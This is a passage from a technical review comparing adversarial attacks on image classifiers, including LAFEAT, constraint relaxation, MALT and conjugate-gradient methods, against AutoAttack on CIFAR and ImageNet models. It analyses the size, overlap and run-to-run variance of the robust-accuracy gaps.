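The gaps were between 0.06 and 0.17 points on 12 of the CIFAR-10 models and all four CIFAR-100 models. They were larger, between 0.22 and 2.26 points, on the other eight CIFAR-10 models, which are MMA and the seven defences from the experiment on single blocks. The table shows four ordinary models followed by six of those seven defences, with A3's results where Liu and colleagues tested the same model. The gap in the table is for the standard version of LAFEAT. The long version allows up to 100,000 iterations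 per image.

| Defence (CIFAR-10) | AutoAttack | LAFEAT | LAFEAT, long | Gap | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 60.04 | 59.97 | 59.94 | 0.07 | 59.98 |
| HYDRA | 57.14 | 57.02 | 56.98 | 0.12 | 57.06 |
| Pre-training | 54.92 | 54.80 | 54.74 | 0.12 | 54.76 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 52.98 | 52.94 | 0.10 | 53.01 |
| CNL | 40.22 | 39.81 | 39.77 | 0.41 | 39.83 |
| Feature Scatter | 36.64 | 36.02 | 35.94 | 0.62 | 36.31 |
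| Interpolation | 36.45 | 35.24 | 35.14 | 1.21 | 36.21 |
| Sensible | 34.22 | 33.39 | 33.33 | 0.83 | 34.00 |
| Stylized | 13.42 | 11.16 | 11.09 | 2.26 | not tested |
| Regularization | 1.35 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 1.13 | 0.89 |

The clearest evidence for LAFEAT comes from Interpolation, where it lowered robust accuracy 1.21 points further than AutoAttack did. A3 had improved on AutoAttack by 0.24 points there, and Ma and colleagues' four-attack ensemble had done worse than AutoAttack. LAFEAT's margin is 121 of the 10,000 test images, far more than a few borderline images that change between runs.

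Extra iterations made much less difference. The long version allows almost 17 times as many iterations as the standard version but lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.10 points on any model.

LAFEAT also compares well with the other attacks described so far. It was stronger than MAMA on all ten models that both papers test, by 0.01 to 0.10 points, although it was allowed three times as many steps. LAFEAT and A3 were both tested on 20 models, and LAFEAT was stronger on 15, tied on one and weaker on four, by at most 0.04 points. The two are almost equal on ordinary models, but LAFEAT was 0.29 to 0.97 points stronger on Feature Scatter, Interpolation, Sensible and Regularization. Liu and colleagues did not include LAFEAT in their experiments.

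### How much the latent features add

LAFEAT combines four changes to basic PGD: latent features, the new loss, the shrinking step size and multiple targets. Yu and colleagues tested all 16 combinations on 14 defences. Adding latent features lowered average accuracy more than adding any other change, whichever changes were already in place. But seven of the 14 are the defences that looked vulnerable in the single-block experiment, and they probably dominate the average.

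In a smaller but cleaner experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a network with standard adversarial training and attacked it with an untargeted form of LAFEAT, with and without latent features. In a second network, they also attached heads to the inner blocks and trained them adversarially along with the output. The table shows robust accuracy.

| Training | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | LAFEAT without latent features | LAFEAT with latent features |
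|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 79.56 | 47.06 | 41.21 | 41.05 |
| Output and inner blocks | 83.53 | 47.17 | 41.50 | 41.26 |

On the standard network, accuracy was 6.01 points lower under LAFEAT than under PGD. The latent features account for 0.16 points of that difference, and the new loss, the step sizes and the extra runs account for the other 5.85. But LAFEAT's lead over AutoAttack on most ordinary models is no larger than 0.16 points, so the latent features could explain that lead. Other methods can evidently achieve similar results, since A3 reaches almost the same accuracy on those models without using latent features.

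Training the inner blocks increased robust accuracy under the full attack by only 0.21 points, and latent features helped the attack slightly more on the network trained this way than on the standard one. These results come from one network of each kind and are weak evidence that such training protects the inner layers.

The case for latent features is stronger for models with misleading gradients. LAFEAT's largest gaps are on the defences where attacks on inner blocks had worked well, as one would expect if it succeeds by bypassing the last layers. But Yu and colleagues don't report how much latent features contribute on each of these models, so the new loss or the many attempts may also account for part of those gaps.

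### Does every model need its own training?

Liu and colleagues briefly dismissed LAFEAT when they introduced A3. They said that it takes an unacceptable amount of time and memory because it has to train new modules for each defence, and that it is impractical because evaluators often have no access to the training data.

Yu and colleagues trained LAFEAT's heads on the original training set, but they report, without giving figures, that using the images under attack instead made a negligible difference, given enough of them. An evaluator already needs labelled images to measure robust accuracy, so the need for training data adds little. Training on test images does not bias the result either, because LAFEAT counts a success only if the unmodified model misclassifies the perturbed image.

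The demands on time and memory are also probably modest. Yu and colleagues put the overhead from the added layers at 0.008% or less. They don't report how long training took, but the model is frozen. An evaluator could therefore pass each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images through it once, store the averaged features and train the heads on those. Liu and colleagues report that AutoAttack made 47.2 million forward passes on AWP and A3 made 4.1 million. An extra 50,000 passes would be few by comparison, even if training is counted as part of the attack.

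A3 also adapts to each model, and the A3 paper describes it as a form of test-time training. The objection must therefore be to the separate training stage that LAFEAT needs before the attack begins, not to adaptation itself.

The remaining objection is that LAFEAT is less convenient to use. AutoAttack requires only a function that returns logits and their gradients, so it runs on a new architecture without changes. For LAFEAT, someone has to find the inner blocks, attach heads and perhaps search for the best layer. Its heads suit networks whose features form a grid of channels, and Yu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks on CIFAR images. On a model that combines several classifiers, it isn't obvious where the heads should go. This is a disadvantage for a leaderboard with many designs, but it doesn't affect whether LAFEAT's lower figures are correct.

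The objection applies fully to BMA, which trains an optimizer on every model it attacks, but mostly doesn't apply to MAMA. An evaluator can use MAMA's trained optimizer on a new model without further training or access to the model's training data or inner layers. MAMA meets Liu and colleagues' demand for convenience better than LAFEAT does, but its gaps are smaller than LAFEAT's. Yang and colleagues tested MAMA only on adversarially trained models, not on defences like Interpolation, where LAFEAT gained the most. They also didn't test whether one optimizer transfers between norms; they trained BMA again for their $\ell_2$ experiments.

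## Other changes to the search: relaxed constraints, chosen targets and conjugate gradients

Three other attacks need no training, and each alters one part of an ordinary gradient search. The Constraint Relaxation Attack (CR) lets the perturbation exceed the budget for part of the search. MALT changes which wrong classes the search targets, and Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG) steps in a direction other than the gradient. CR and MALT were compared with the full AutoAttack ensemble, while ACG was compared only with APGD.

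### Stepping outside the budget

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* that PGD's clipping after each step can trap an attack at a poor local solution when the way out passes through images just outside the allowed region. Their method, constraint relaxation (CR), uses such images as intermediate points in the search.

Suppose an attacker may change each of two pixels by up to 8 brightness levels. The table gives invented values of the margin loss for several changes.

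| Change to second pixel | −8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the first pixel changes by +8 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Loss if the first pixel changes by +12 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

When an attack has moved the first pixel to +8 and the second to −8, the loss is −1, and raising the second pixel would at first lower it. If the first pixel can temporarily go to +12, the loss increases throughout the second pixel's rise to +8. Returning the first pixel to +8 then leaves a loss of +1, so the model misclassifies an image within the budget.

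CR takes up to 150 steps towards each target class, in five periods of 30. The step size $\alpha$ is half the budget in the first period and halves each period after that. The limit on each pixel's change is $\epsilon + \alpha$ for the first ten steps of a period, $\epsilon$ for the next ten, $\epsilon - \alpha$ for a single step, and $\epsilon$ again for the last nine. With a budget of 8/255, the limits in brightness levels are as follows.

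| Steps | Step size | Limit in the first ten steps | Limit on the 21st step | Limit on the other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 31–60 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 61–90 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 91–120 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 121–150 | 0.25 | 8.25 | 7.75 | 8 |

The tighter limit moves pixels off the edge and acts as a partial restart. After every step, CR also clips a copy of the image to the original budget and checks whether the model misclassifies the copy. It can therefore succeed while the search is outside that budget, but it counts only images within it.

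Pan and colleagues also justify the wider limit by the size of the search region it allows. Raising the limit from 8 to 12 multiplies the region's volume by $1.5^{3072}$, or about $10^{541}$, for a CIFAR-10 image. This argument is weak, since a few hundred steps explore almost none of either region. They suggest, more plausibly, that adversarial training prepares a model only for perturbations within the budget, so larger ones may be useful during the search.

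CR also chooses its targets differently from AutoAttack. It first runs ordinary PGD, then targets the wrong classes with the highest probabilities at the end of that run. The number of targets is the logarithm of the number of classes, rounded down. Pan and colleagues don't give the base, but natural logarithms would mean two targets on CIFAR-10, four on CIFAR-100 and six on ImageNet. The whole attack has five restarts. From the second onwards, it continues only with images whose margin loss was below 0.05 on the previous attempt, presumably those closest to an error. A3 drops images for the same reason.

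### Results on 105 models

Pan and colleagues ran CR three times on each of 105 RobustBench models and averaged the results. CR gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of them and, by their count, used about 1/38 as many forward passes. The gaps in the table come from the individual figures they list for 50 highly ranked models.

| Dataset | Models tested | CR stronger | Models with listed figures | Median gap | Range of gaps |
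|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 54 | 30 | 0.095 | −0.03 to 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30 | 28 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.35 |
| ImageNet | 15 | 13 | 5 | 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.10 |

The largest gap between AutoAttack and CR is on Mixing, the CIFAR-10 model that combines two classifiers. It classified 68.06% of images correctly under AutoAttack and 67.35% under CR. The chain of 17 attacks that began with PMA had lowered this to 67.07%, so CR alone achieved most of the chain's reduction beyond AutoAttack. The largest CIFAR-100 gap is on another combination of classifiers by the same designers. On Geometry, CR's lead was 0.52 points, while A3's had been no more than 0.16. No other listed gap is above 0.26.

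Of the ten models on which CR did not win, six are CIFAR-10 models and two come from each of the other datasets. CR was weaker by 0.03 points on one CIFAR-10 model and by 0.06 and 0.02 points on the two ImageNet models. These differences amount to one to three images each. Pan and colleagues list no results for the other seven models, so those could be ties or losses of any size. On CIFAR-10, CR won on 29 of the 30 listed models but on only 25 of the 30 unlisted ones, which rank lower. The missing figures would be useful because earlier attacks varied most on less robust models with misleading gradients.

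A3 appears to be about as strong as CR. AWP classified 59.98% of images correctly under both attacks. For the three other models with figures from both papers here, one for CIFAR-10 and two for CIFAR-100, accuracy under the two attacks differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. Pan and colleagues mention A3's speed but did not run the attack.

They checked whether CR's lead over AutoAttack was luck. On one CIFAR-10 model, CR broke every image that AutoAttack broke, plus 18 more. They then ran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 different random seeds. It never broke ten of them, and it broke each of the other eight in 5% to 47% of runs. The average success rate over all 18 was 12.56%, so one more run of AutoAttack should break about two of them on average. This is much better evidence than comparing one total from each attack, though it covers only one model.

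On a second CIFAR-10 model, CR broke 15 images that AutoAttack missed but missed five that AutoAttack broke, so their robust accuracy figures differ by 0.10 points. AutoAttack's figure was at least 0.15 points too high because it counted the 15 images that CR broke as robust. Only 6,716 of the 10,000 images withstood both attacks.

### Relaxation provides the lead

To isolate the effect of relaxing the limit, Pan and colleagues ran the same attack with the limit fixed at $\epsilon$. The table shows the three highest-ranked models for each of two datasets.

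| Model | AutoAttack | CR with a fixed limit | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rank 1 | 73.71 | 73.71 | 73.59 |
| CIFAR-10, rank 2 | 72.08 | 72.12 | 71.85 |
| CIFAR-10, rank 3 | 71.59 | 71.61 | 71.42 |
| CIFAR-100, rank 1 | 42.67 | 42.76 | 42.57 |
| CIFAR-100, rank 2 | 39.18 | 39.27 | 39.13 |
| CIFAR-100, rank 3 | 38.83 | 38.85 | 38.67 |

With a fixed limit, the attack tied with AutoAttack on one model and was slightly weaker on the other five. Changing the limit made it stronger than AutoAttack on all six, so its whole lead on these models comes from relaxation. The experiment apparently removed both the wider limit and the single tighter step, so it doesn't show which of them matters.

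Relaxation helped less when Pan and colleagues added it to AutoAttack's APGD components. Robust accuracy fell by 0.03 and 0.05 points on two CIFAR-10 models where CR on its own had led by 0.18 and 0.10 points. They conclude that the benefit of relaxation depends on how the attack it is added to searches, and that each attack may need its own version. Another possible reason for the difference is that CR picks its targets after a PGD run.

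### Ranking targets by distance

AutoAttack picks its nine target classes by their logits alone. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, argue that a class with a lower logit may be easier to reach. Their method, Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting, estimates how far the image is from each wrong class $j$:

$$d_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert} .$$

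The numerator is the lead the attack must eliminate, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which changing the image can reduce that lead. For a linear classifier, $d_j$ is exactly the Euclidean distance to the point where class $j$ ties with the correct class. The following invented example uses the earlier logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct.

| | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
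|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Lead of the correct class | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Size of the gradient difference | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Estimated distance | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Rank by logit | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank by distance | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the budget allows a distance of 3, only class 3 is within reach. An attacker with time for only one target would need to choose the closest class rather than the one with the highest logit. In two of Melamed and colleagues' ImageNet examples, AutoAttack failed and MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits.

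MALT calculates distances for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and attacks the nine nearest. It runs APGD on each with AutoAttack's default settings and the DLR loss, so it is essentially AutoAttack's targeted DLR component with a different list of targets. Extending the calculation to all ImageNet classes gave the same robust accuracy on the one model tested, so 100 candidates seem to be enough. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so a new ranking could only change the order in which they are attacked.

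The distances are reliable only if the gradients stay roughly constant on the way to an adversarial example. Melamed and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks with smooth activations, in directions perpendicular to the data. On real robust networks, they found that gradients changed very little along random directions but more along adversarial ones. Their plots also look less linear for an image that AutoAttack failed to break. They suspect that this is typical of hard images, which would make the assumption weakest on the images where MALT could improve on AutoAttack.

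The result for linear classifiers also applies to Euclidean distance, but the experiments limit the largest change to any pixel. For that limit, the right denominator would be the sum of the absolute gradient differences, which could rank the classes differently.

Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with the full AutoAttack on four CIFAR-100 and five ImageNet models. The table adds CR's results on the CIFAR-100 models, for which both papers give the same AutoAttack figures. In the MALT experiments, newer software versions slightly changed the ImageNet figures, so CR's ImageNet results aren't comparable.

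| Model | AutoAttack | MALT | Gap | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 (Wang) | 42.67 | 42.66 | 0.01 | 42.57 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 (Cui) | 39.18 | 39.18 | 0 | 39.10 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 (Wang) | 38.83 | 38.79 | 0.04 | 38.67 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal) | 36.88 | 36.81 | 0.07 | 36.87 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.90 | 59.84 | 0.06 | – |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.88 | 58.82 | 0.06 | – |
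| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 57.96 | 57.94 | 0.02 | – |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 56.56 | 56.54 | 0.02 | – |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 56.52 | 56.48 | 0.04 | – |

The gaps between MALT and AutoAttack are tiny, at most seven of 10,000 CIFAR-100 images and three of 5,000 ImageNet images. Melamed and colleagues write that MALT broke more images than AutoAttack on every model, but the two attacks tied on one.

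They also report that MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke. This is harder to assess on CIFAR-100, because APGD's randomness makes results for individual images vary between runs. To avoid crediting MALT with lucky runs, they counted a new success only if its target class was outside the nine that AutoAttack targets. This makes each counted success more convincing, but they don't explain how they treated images that AutoAttack broke and MALT missed by chance. If they left those out, the comparison on CIFAR-100 could hardly have favoured AutoAttack.

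On ImageNet, five wins out of five suggest a real advantage, although three of them were by only one or two images. CR was stronger than MALT on three of the four CIFAR-100 models, and it probably used fewer targets per restart. A better list of targets therefore doesn't find all the adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses.

### Steps that depart from the gradient

ACG chooses no targets in advance. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, adapted it from an old method for solving linear equations. Each new direction combines the current gradient with the previous direction. If $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss at step $k$ and $s_k$ is the search direction, the update is

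$$\beta_k = \frac{\langle -g_k,\; g_{k-1} - g_k\rangle}{\langle s_{k-1},\; g_{k-1} - g_k\rangle}, \qquad s_k = g_k + \beta_k s_{k-1}, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = P\!\left(x^{(k)} + \eta_k \operatorname{sign}(s_k)\right),$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. If the denominator is zero, ACG sets $\beta_k$ to zero and follows the gradient. The step size $\eta_k$ follows APGD's rule.

The resulting direction can oppose the gradient at some pixels. In a two-pixel example, the previous gradient and direction are both (4, 2), and the new gradient is (3, 1). The difference between the gradients is (1, 1), so $\beta_k = -4/6$ and the new direction is (1/3, −1/3). PGD would raise both pixels again, while ACG raises the first and lowers the second. If both pixels were already at their upper limit, PGD's step would leave the image unchanged, but ACG would move the second pixel below its limit.

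Negative values of $\beta_k$, like the one in this example, were important to ACG's performance. Many uses of the conjugate gradient method replace them with zero. When Yamamura and colleagues did this on three models, ACG became slightly weaker than APGD on two and lost most of its lead on the third.

ACG broke more images than APGD on 63 of 64 RobustBench models, usually by less than one percentage point. Both attacks used the margin loss and five restarts of 100 iterations. A single run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of APGD on about three quarters of the models.

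The incorrect class with the highest logit changed at least once during the attack on 42.47% of CIFAR-10 images with ACG and 1.36% with APGD, so APGD mostly keeps its initial target. On images where ACG succeeded and APGD failed, the two attacks targeted different classes 96.14% of the time. These results are consistent with MALT's premise that the incorrect class with the highest logit is sometimes a bad target.

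Conjugate directions help most in the early steps. On MMA, using them only while the step size was $2\epsilon$, and gradients afterwards, worked as well as using them throughout, as ACG does. Using gradients first and conjugate directions afterwards was only slightly better than APGD.

None of this shows that ACG outperforms AutoAttack, because Yamamura and colleagues never ran the ensemble. The two can be compared on models that Liu and colleagues tested for A3, once ACG's success rates are converted to robust accuracy, as they are here.

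| Defence (CIFAR-10) | APGD, five restarts | ACG, five restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 60.44 | 60.30 | 60.04 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 60.41 | 59.97 | 59.53 |
| Pre-training | 56.18 | 55.64 | 54.92 |
| MMA | 50.33 | 44.23 | 41.51 |

AutoAttack was stronger on all four, even on MMA, where ACG had its largest gain over APGD. ACG had at most 500 iterations and no targeted runs, so these results are weak evidence of how well it could do with AutoAttack's resources.

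Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) introduced a successor to ACG, called ReACG, in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*. They noticed that the size of $\beta_k$ occasionally reached about 500. The previous direction then far outweighs the current gradient, so ACG takes nearly the same step again. When $\beta_k$ is too large, ReACG recalculates it with gradients scaled to length 1. ReACG also delays the first chance to halve the step size from iteration 22 to iteration 43.

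With the DLR loss and 100 iterations, ReACG was the strongest of the three attacks on 28 of 30 models. On CIFAR models, ACG was stronger than ReACG from about 400 iterations. The comparison again left out AutoAttack, but Pan and colleagues' AutoAttack figures for the ten CIFAR-10 models are 0.33 to 1.66 points lower than ReACG's. ReACG in this form could therefore replace APGD but not the ensemble.

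### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

The largest recent lead over AutoAttack is on DUCAT, an unusual defence that adds a dummy class for each real class and treats a prediction of the dummy as a prediction of the real one. An ordinary attack can therefore push an image into the dummy class without causing an error. The Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack, which Yu and colleagues published in 2026, pushes the image away from both classes. On a CIFAR-10 model with this defence, 100 steps lowered robust accuracy 26.6 points further than AutoAttack did, and a multi-targeted version with 1,000 steps lowered it by another 2.49 points. AutoAttack fails badly here because it pursues the wrong objective, so the result doesn't show how well AutoAttack searches on ordinary classifiers.

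Scionis and colleagues built the minimum-norm version of APGD in their ensemble to find the smallest successful perturbation. It has something in common with both CR and MALT. It changes the radius of the allowed region for each image during a single run, and it starts from a gradient-based estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. This estimate uses the gradient norm that matches the type of perturbation, whereas MALT's linear result does not use the matching norm for pixel limits.

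Other recent work focuses more on speed or theory. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) speeds up PGD and reports that fixed-step PGD is weaker than RobustBench's ensemble on ImageNet, but within about 1% of it. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) takes it as established that attacks can do better without combining several methods. This holds for CR and A3 on most models, but not for PMA.

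Language models can now write attacks too. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether they can break published defences without human help. It scores each attempt on 1,000 images and reports the average accuracy that remains, where doing nothing scores 85.8%. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can break a defence at all, but it doesn't compare attacks with AutoAttack on the full test set, and a difference of 0.1 points would be a single image.

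Implementations of the same attack can differ by far more than any of the gaps on ordinary models. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks and found APGD among the few that were consistently best. But on CIFAR-10, APGD's score for how closely it approached the best known results was 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. A paper that runs a poor implementation of APGD could report a large win for almost any new attack. CR and MALT avoid this problem at least on the four CIFAR-100 models they share, where both papers report the same AutoAttack figures.

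## How large the gaps are

New attacks that beat AutoAttack on ordinary adversarially trained models usually do so by about 0.1 percentage points or less. Larger gaps mostly occur on models with signs of gradient masking and on classifiers that mix the outputs of several others, so the table lists those models separately. A negative gap means AutoAttack was stronger.

| Attack | Opponent | Ordinary models | Median gap | Largest gap | Masked or mixed models |
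|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3, main experiment | AutoAttack | 41 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 6 models, 0.22 to 0.46 |
| A3, supplement | AutoAttack | 13 | 0.02 | 0.14 | none |
| LAFEAT | AutoAttack, published figures | 16 | at most 0.12 | 0.17 | 8 models, 0.22 to 2.26 |
| MAMA, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 11 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1 model, 0.40 |
| CR, listed models | AutoAttack | 48 | about 0.09 | 0.52 | 2 models, 0.35 and 0.71 |
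| MALT | AutoAttack | 9 | 0.04 | 0.07 | none |
| PMA | AutoAttack | 29, including Mixing | −0.12 (mean) | 0.03 | Mixing, −0.37 |
| MD-MT | AutoAttack | 11 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 6 models, −1.08 to 0.06 |
| MD | AutoAttack | 11 | −0.37 | −0.14 | 6 models, −8.61 to −0.77 |
| ACG | APGD only | – | – | – | – |

Sorting A3's six models this way is not circular, because there is evidence of masking besides the large gaps. Ma and colleagues found imbalanced gradients in four of the models, and the earlier results for CNL and Regularization also point to masking. The evidence is weaker for MAMA's one exception, the LS model, which is in the last column only because its name suggests label smoothing.

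CR's gap of 0.52 on Geometry is the only large one among the ordinary models, and Geometry may not belong with them. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested their own defence, OA-AT, with an attack that rescales a model's logits. They note that this attack works on some defences with gradient masking, and one of the two papers they cite for it is an evaluation of Geometry.

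The rows share many models, so the table has far fewer independent observations than its counts suggest. AWP appears in seven of the ten rows. The four attacks that beat AutoAttack on AWP did so by 0.06 or 0.07 points.

### From points to images

Each CIFAR test set has 10,000 images, so a gap of 0.1 percentage points is 10 images. ImageNet tests usually use 5,000, so one image is 0.02 points. A3's median gap is therefore nine images.

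A gap can also be measured as a share of the images that AutoAttack failed to break. On AWP, AutoAttack left 6,004 images unbroken and A3 left 5,998, a reduction of 0.1%. On Regularization, AutoAttack left 135, A3 left 89 and LAFEAT left 22. LAFEAT's gap there is only 1.13 points, but it reduced the number of unbroken images by five sixths.

A robust accuracy measured on $N$ images also has a sampling error. If the measured share is $p$, its standard error is

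$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

which is 0.49 points at 60% accuracy on 10,000 images and 0.69 points on 5,000. So a model that scores 60% on the CIFAR-10 test set could easily score 59% or 61% on another 10,000 images of the same kind.

A 0.1-point gap matters even though it is smaller than the sampling error, because both attacks ran on the same images and an adversarial example for any of those images is valid whatever the size of the test set. The sampling error limits how precisely we can estimate accuracy on untested images.

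### What a net gap hides

Two attacks with similar totals may break different images. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the new attack breaks and $c$ the number that only AutoAttack breaks. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad \text{AutoAttack's overestimate} \;\ge\; \frac{b}{N}.$$

Suppose 6,588 of 10,000 images withstand AutoAttack and 6,578 withstand another attack, a gap of 10 images, or 0.10 percentage points. The second attack may have broken 25 images that AutoAttack missed and failed on 15 that AutoAttack broke. Only 6,563 images would then withstand both attacks, so AutoAttack would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 0.25 points.

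Few papers report enough to work out $b$ and $c$. Liu and colleagues give only totals for A3, as do Ma and colleagues for their comparison of their ensemble with AutoAttack. Pan and colleagues counted the overlap for CR on two CIFAR-10 models. Melamed and colleagues say that MALT broke everything AutoAttack broke, though their method of counting successes on CIFAR-100 makes this hard to assess for that dataset.

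Addepalli and colleagues ran an older multi-targeted attack alongside AutoAttack and reported the accuracy under each and under both together, which is enough to calculate how often both attacks succeed on the same input.

| Attack and model | Broken only by this attack | Broken only by AutoAttack | Net gap in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR, one CIFAR-10 model | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| CR, another CIFAR-10 model | 15 | 5 | 10 |
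| Multi-targeted, AWP on CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Multi-targeted, OA-AT on CIFAR-10 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Multi-targeted, OA-AT on CIFAR-100 | 1 | 15 | −14 |

AutoAttack and the multi-targeted attack both reduced the AWP network's robust accuracy to 56.17%, but each broke two images that the other missed. This network is deeper than the CIFAR-10 AWP model in the A3 tests. Adding the multi-targeted attack to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by another 0.02 percentage points on this network and by 0.01 on the two OA-AT networks.

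A fourth model, AWP on CIFAR-100, is missing from the table because its figures contradict each other. The paper's overlap test reports 29.92% accuracy under AutoAttack and 29.91% under the combination, but its main results report 29.59% under AutoAttack alone. The combination includes AutoAttack, so accuracy under it can't be higher than under AutoAttack alone. The 29.92% is also the model's accuracy under a different attack, GAMA, so someone probably copied the wrong number.

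On the OA-AT network for CIFAR-10, AutoAttack and the multi-targeted attack together failed to break 5,803 images. Liu and colleagues report that A3 failed to break 5,798 on what appears to be the same network. If it is, A3 broke at least five images that neither of the other attacks broke.

The overlap also determines how well a gap should carry over to new images. The gap's standard error is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}$ images, because the images on which the attacks agree cancel out. In the invented example, that is $\sqrt{40}$, or 6.3 images, so the gap is 0.10 ± 0.06 points. CR's 18 to 0 split gives 0.18 ± 0.04 points, which is much firmer evidence of a general advantage than a similar gap with many disagreements would be.

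### How much AutoAttack varies between runs

AutoAttack uses random numbers. Users can fix the seed; otherwise, each component draws its own (Croce and Hein, 2020, *AutoAttack* code page). Two runs on the same model may therefore give slightly different totals, and this alone could explain a gap of one or two images.

The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from Pan and colleagues, who ran AutoAttack with 100 seeds on the 18 images that only CR had broken. Its average success rate on those images was 12.56%, which is enough to estimate roughly how much its total varies.

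Suppose AutoAttack breaks image $i$ in a share $p_i$ of runs. If the images behave independently, the number it breaks has variance $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$. A single run misses image $i$ with probability $1-p_i$, so adding up $p_i$ over the images that one run missed gives an estimate of the same sum:

$$18 \times 0.1256 \approx 2.3, \qquad \sqrt{2.3} \approx 1.5 \text{ images}.$$

That is a standard deviation of 0.015 points. The true value is probably a little higher, because CR may also have missed some images that AutoAttack breaks only occasionally. Even so, a typical gap of nine images is about six times this deviation, while a gap of two images on a single model is very weak evidence of a real difference. The estimate comes from one model with reliable gradients, and AutoAttack may vary more on models with misleading gradients.

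Published figures give a less direct check. Both Ma and colleagues and Croce and Hein list AutoAttack results for eight CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. The figures differ by 0.01 to 0.03 percentage points on six of the models, by 0.07 on MMA and by 0.08 on UAT. If the estimate above is about right, the two larger differences are hard to explain by seeds alone. On MMA, Liu and colleagues list the same 41.51% as Ma and colleagues, not the 41.44% on the code page, so a change in the software or the model file may be responsible.

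The AutoAttack figures in the A3 paper are less useful for this purpose. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models it shares with the code page, 21 have the same AutoAttack accuracy to two decimal places, whereas none of Ma and colleagues' eight figures matched exactly. Liu and colleagues therefore seem likely to have taken most of their figures from the published list. This doesn't make A3's own results less valid, but it would mean that most of its gaps are measured against one AutoAttack run from another laboratory.

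Liu and colleagues list a small OA-AT network, a ResNet-18, with 80.24% accuracy on unperturbed images, 51.06% under AutoAttack and 51.02% under A3. Addepalli and colleagues, who designed OA-AT, list a ResNet-18 with the same 80.24% but only 50.88% under AutoAttack. If these are the same network, the second AutoAttack figure means that A3 fooled 14 fewer images than AutoAttack instead of four more. The 18-image difference between the two AutoAttack results is far too large to come from random seeds, so the papers may have used two versions of the network that happen to share a clean accuracy. For the larger OA-AT network on CIFAR-10, the two papers' clean and AutoAttack figures agree exactly.

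### Tests by other researchers

Researchers who propose a defence have no particular reason to favour a new attack over AutoAttack. Addepalli and colleagues tested their ResNet-18 with nine attacks to check that its robustness didn't come from gradient masking. Each targeted run counts as one run in the table.

| Attack | Steps per run | Runs per image | Robust accuracy | Images left beyond AutoAttack's |
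|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100, plus Square's queries | 20 | 50.88 | 0 |
| GAMA, multi-targeted | 100 | 5 | 50.90 | 2 |
| ODI with PGD | 100 | 100 | 50.94 | 6 |
| MD-MT | 100 | 10 | 51.19 | 31 |
| Logit scaling | 100 | 20 | 51.26 | 38 |
| GAMA | 100 | 1 | 51.40 | 52 |
| MD | 100 | 1 | 51.47 | 59 |
| PGD, many restarts | 50 | 1,000 | 55.37 | 449 |
| PGD, long run | 1,000 | 1 | 56.15 | 527 |

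None of the other attacks beat AutoAttack. This was expected for MD, which was also weaker than AutoAttack on all 17 models its inventors tested, and its 0.59-point deficit here is within the range they found. MD-MT did worse than expected. On the 11 ordinary models in Ma and colleagues' tests, it was never more than 0.08 points weaker than AutoAttack, but here it was 0.31 points weaker with the same 1,000 steps per image. The model may suit MD-MT badly, or the two groups may have run the attack differently, but results from one model aren't enough to tell.

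GAMA's result is not independent, since Addepalli is one of its inventors. The inventors had reported that its multi-targeted form beat AutoAttack by 0.17 points on TRADES, but on this model it lost by two images. Addepalli and colleagues also compare the single-run form with AutoAttack on 28 combinations of defence, network and dataset at small budgets (4/255 on SVHN, which contains house-number photographs, and 8/255 on the rest). AutoAttack was stronger every time, by 0.12 to 0.60 points.

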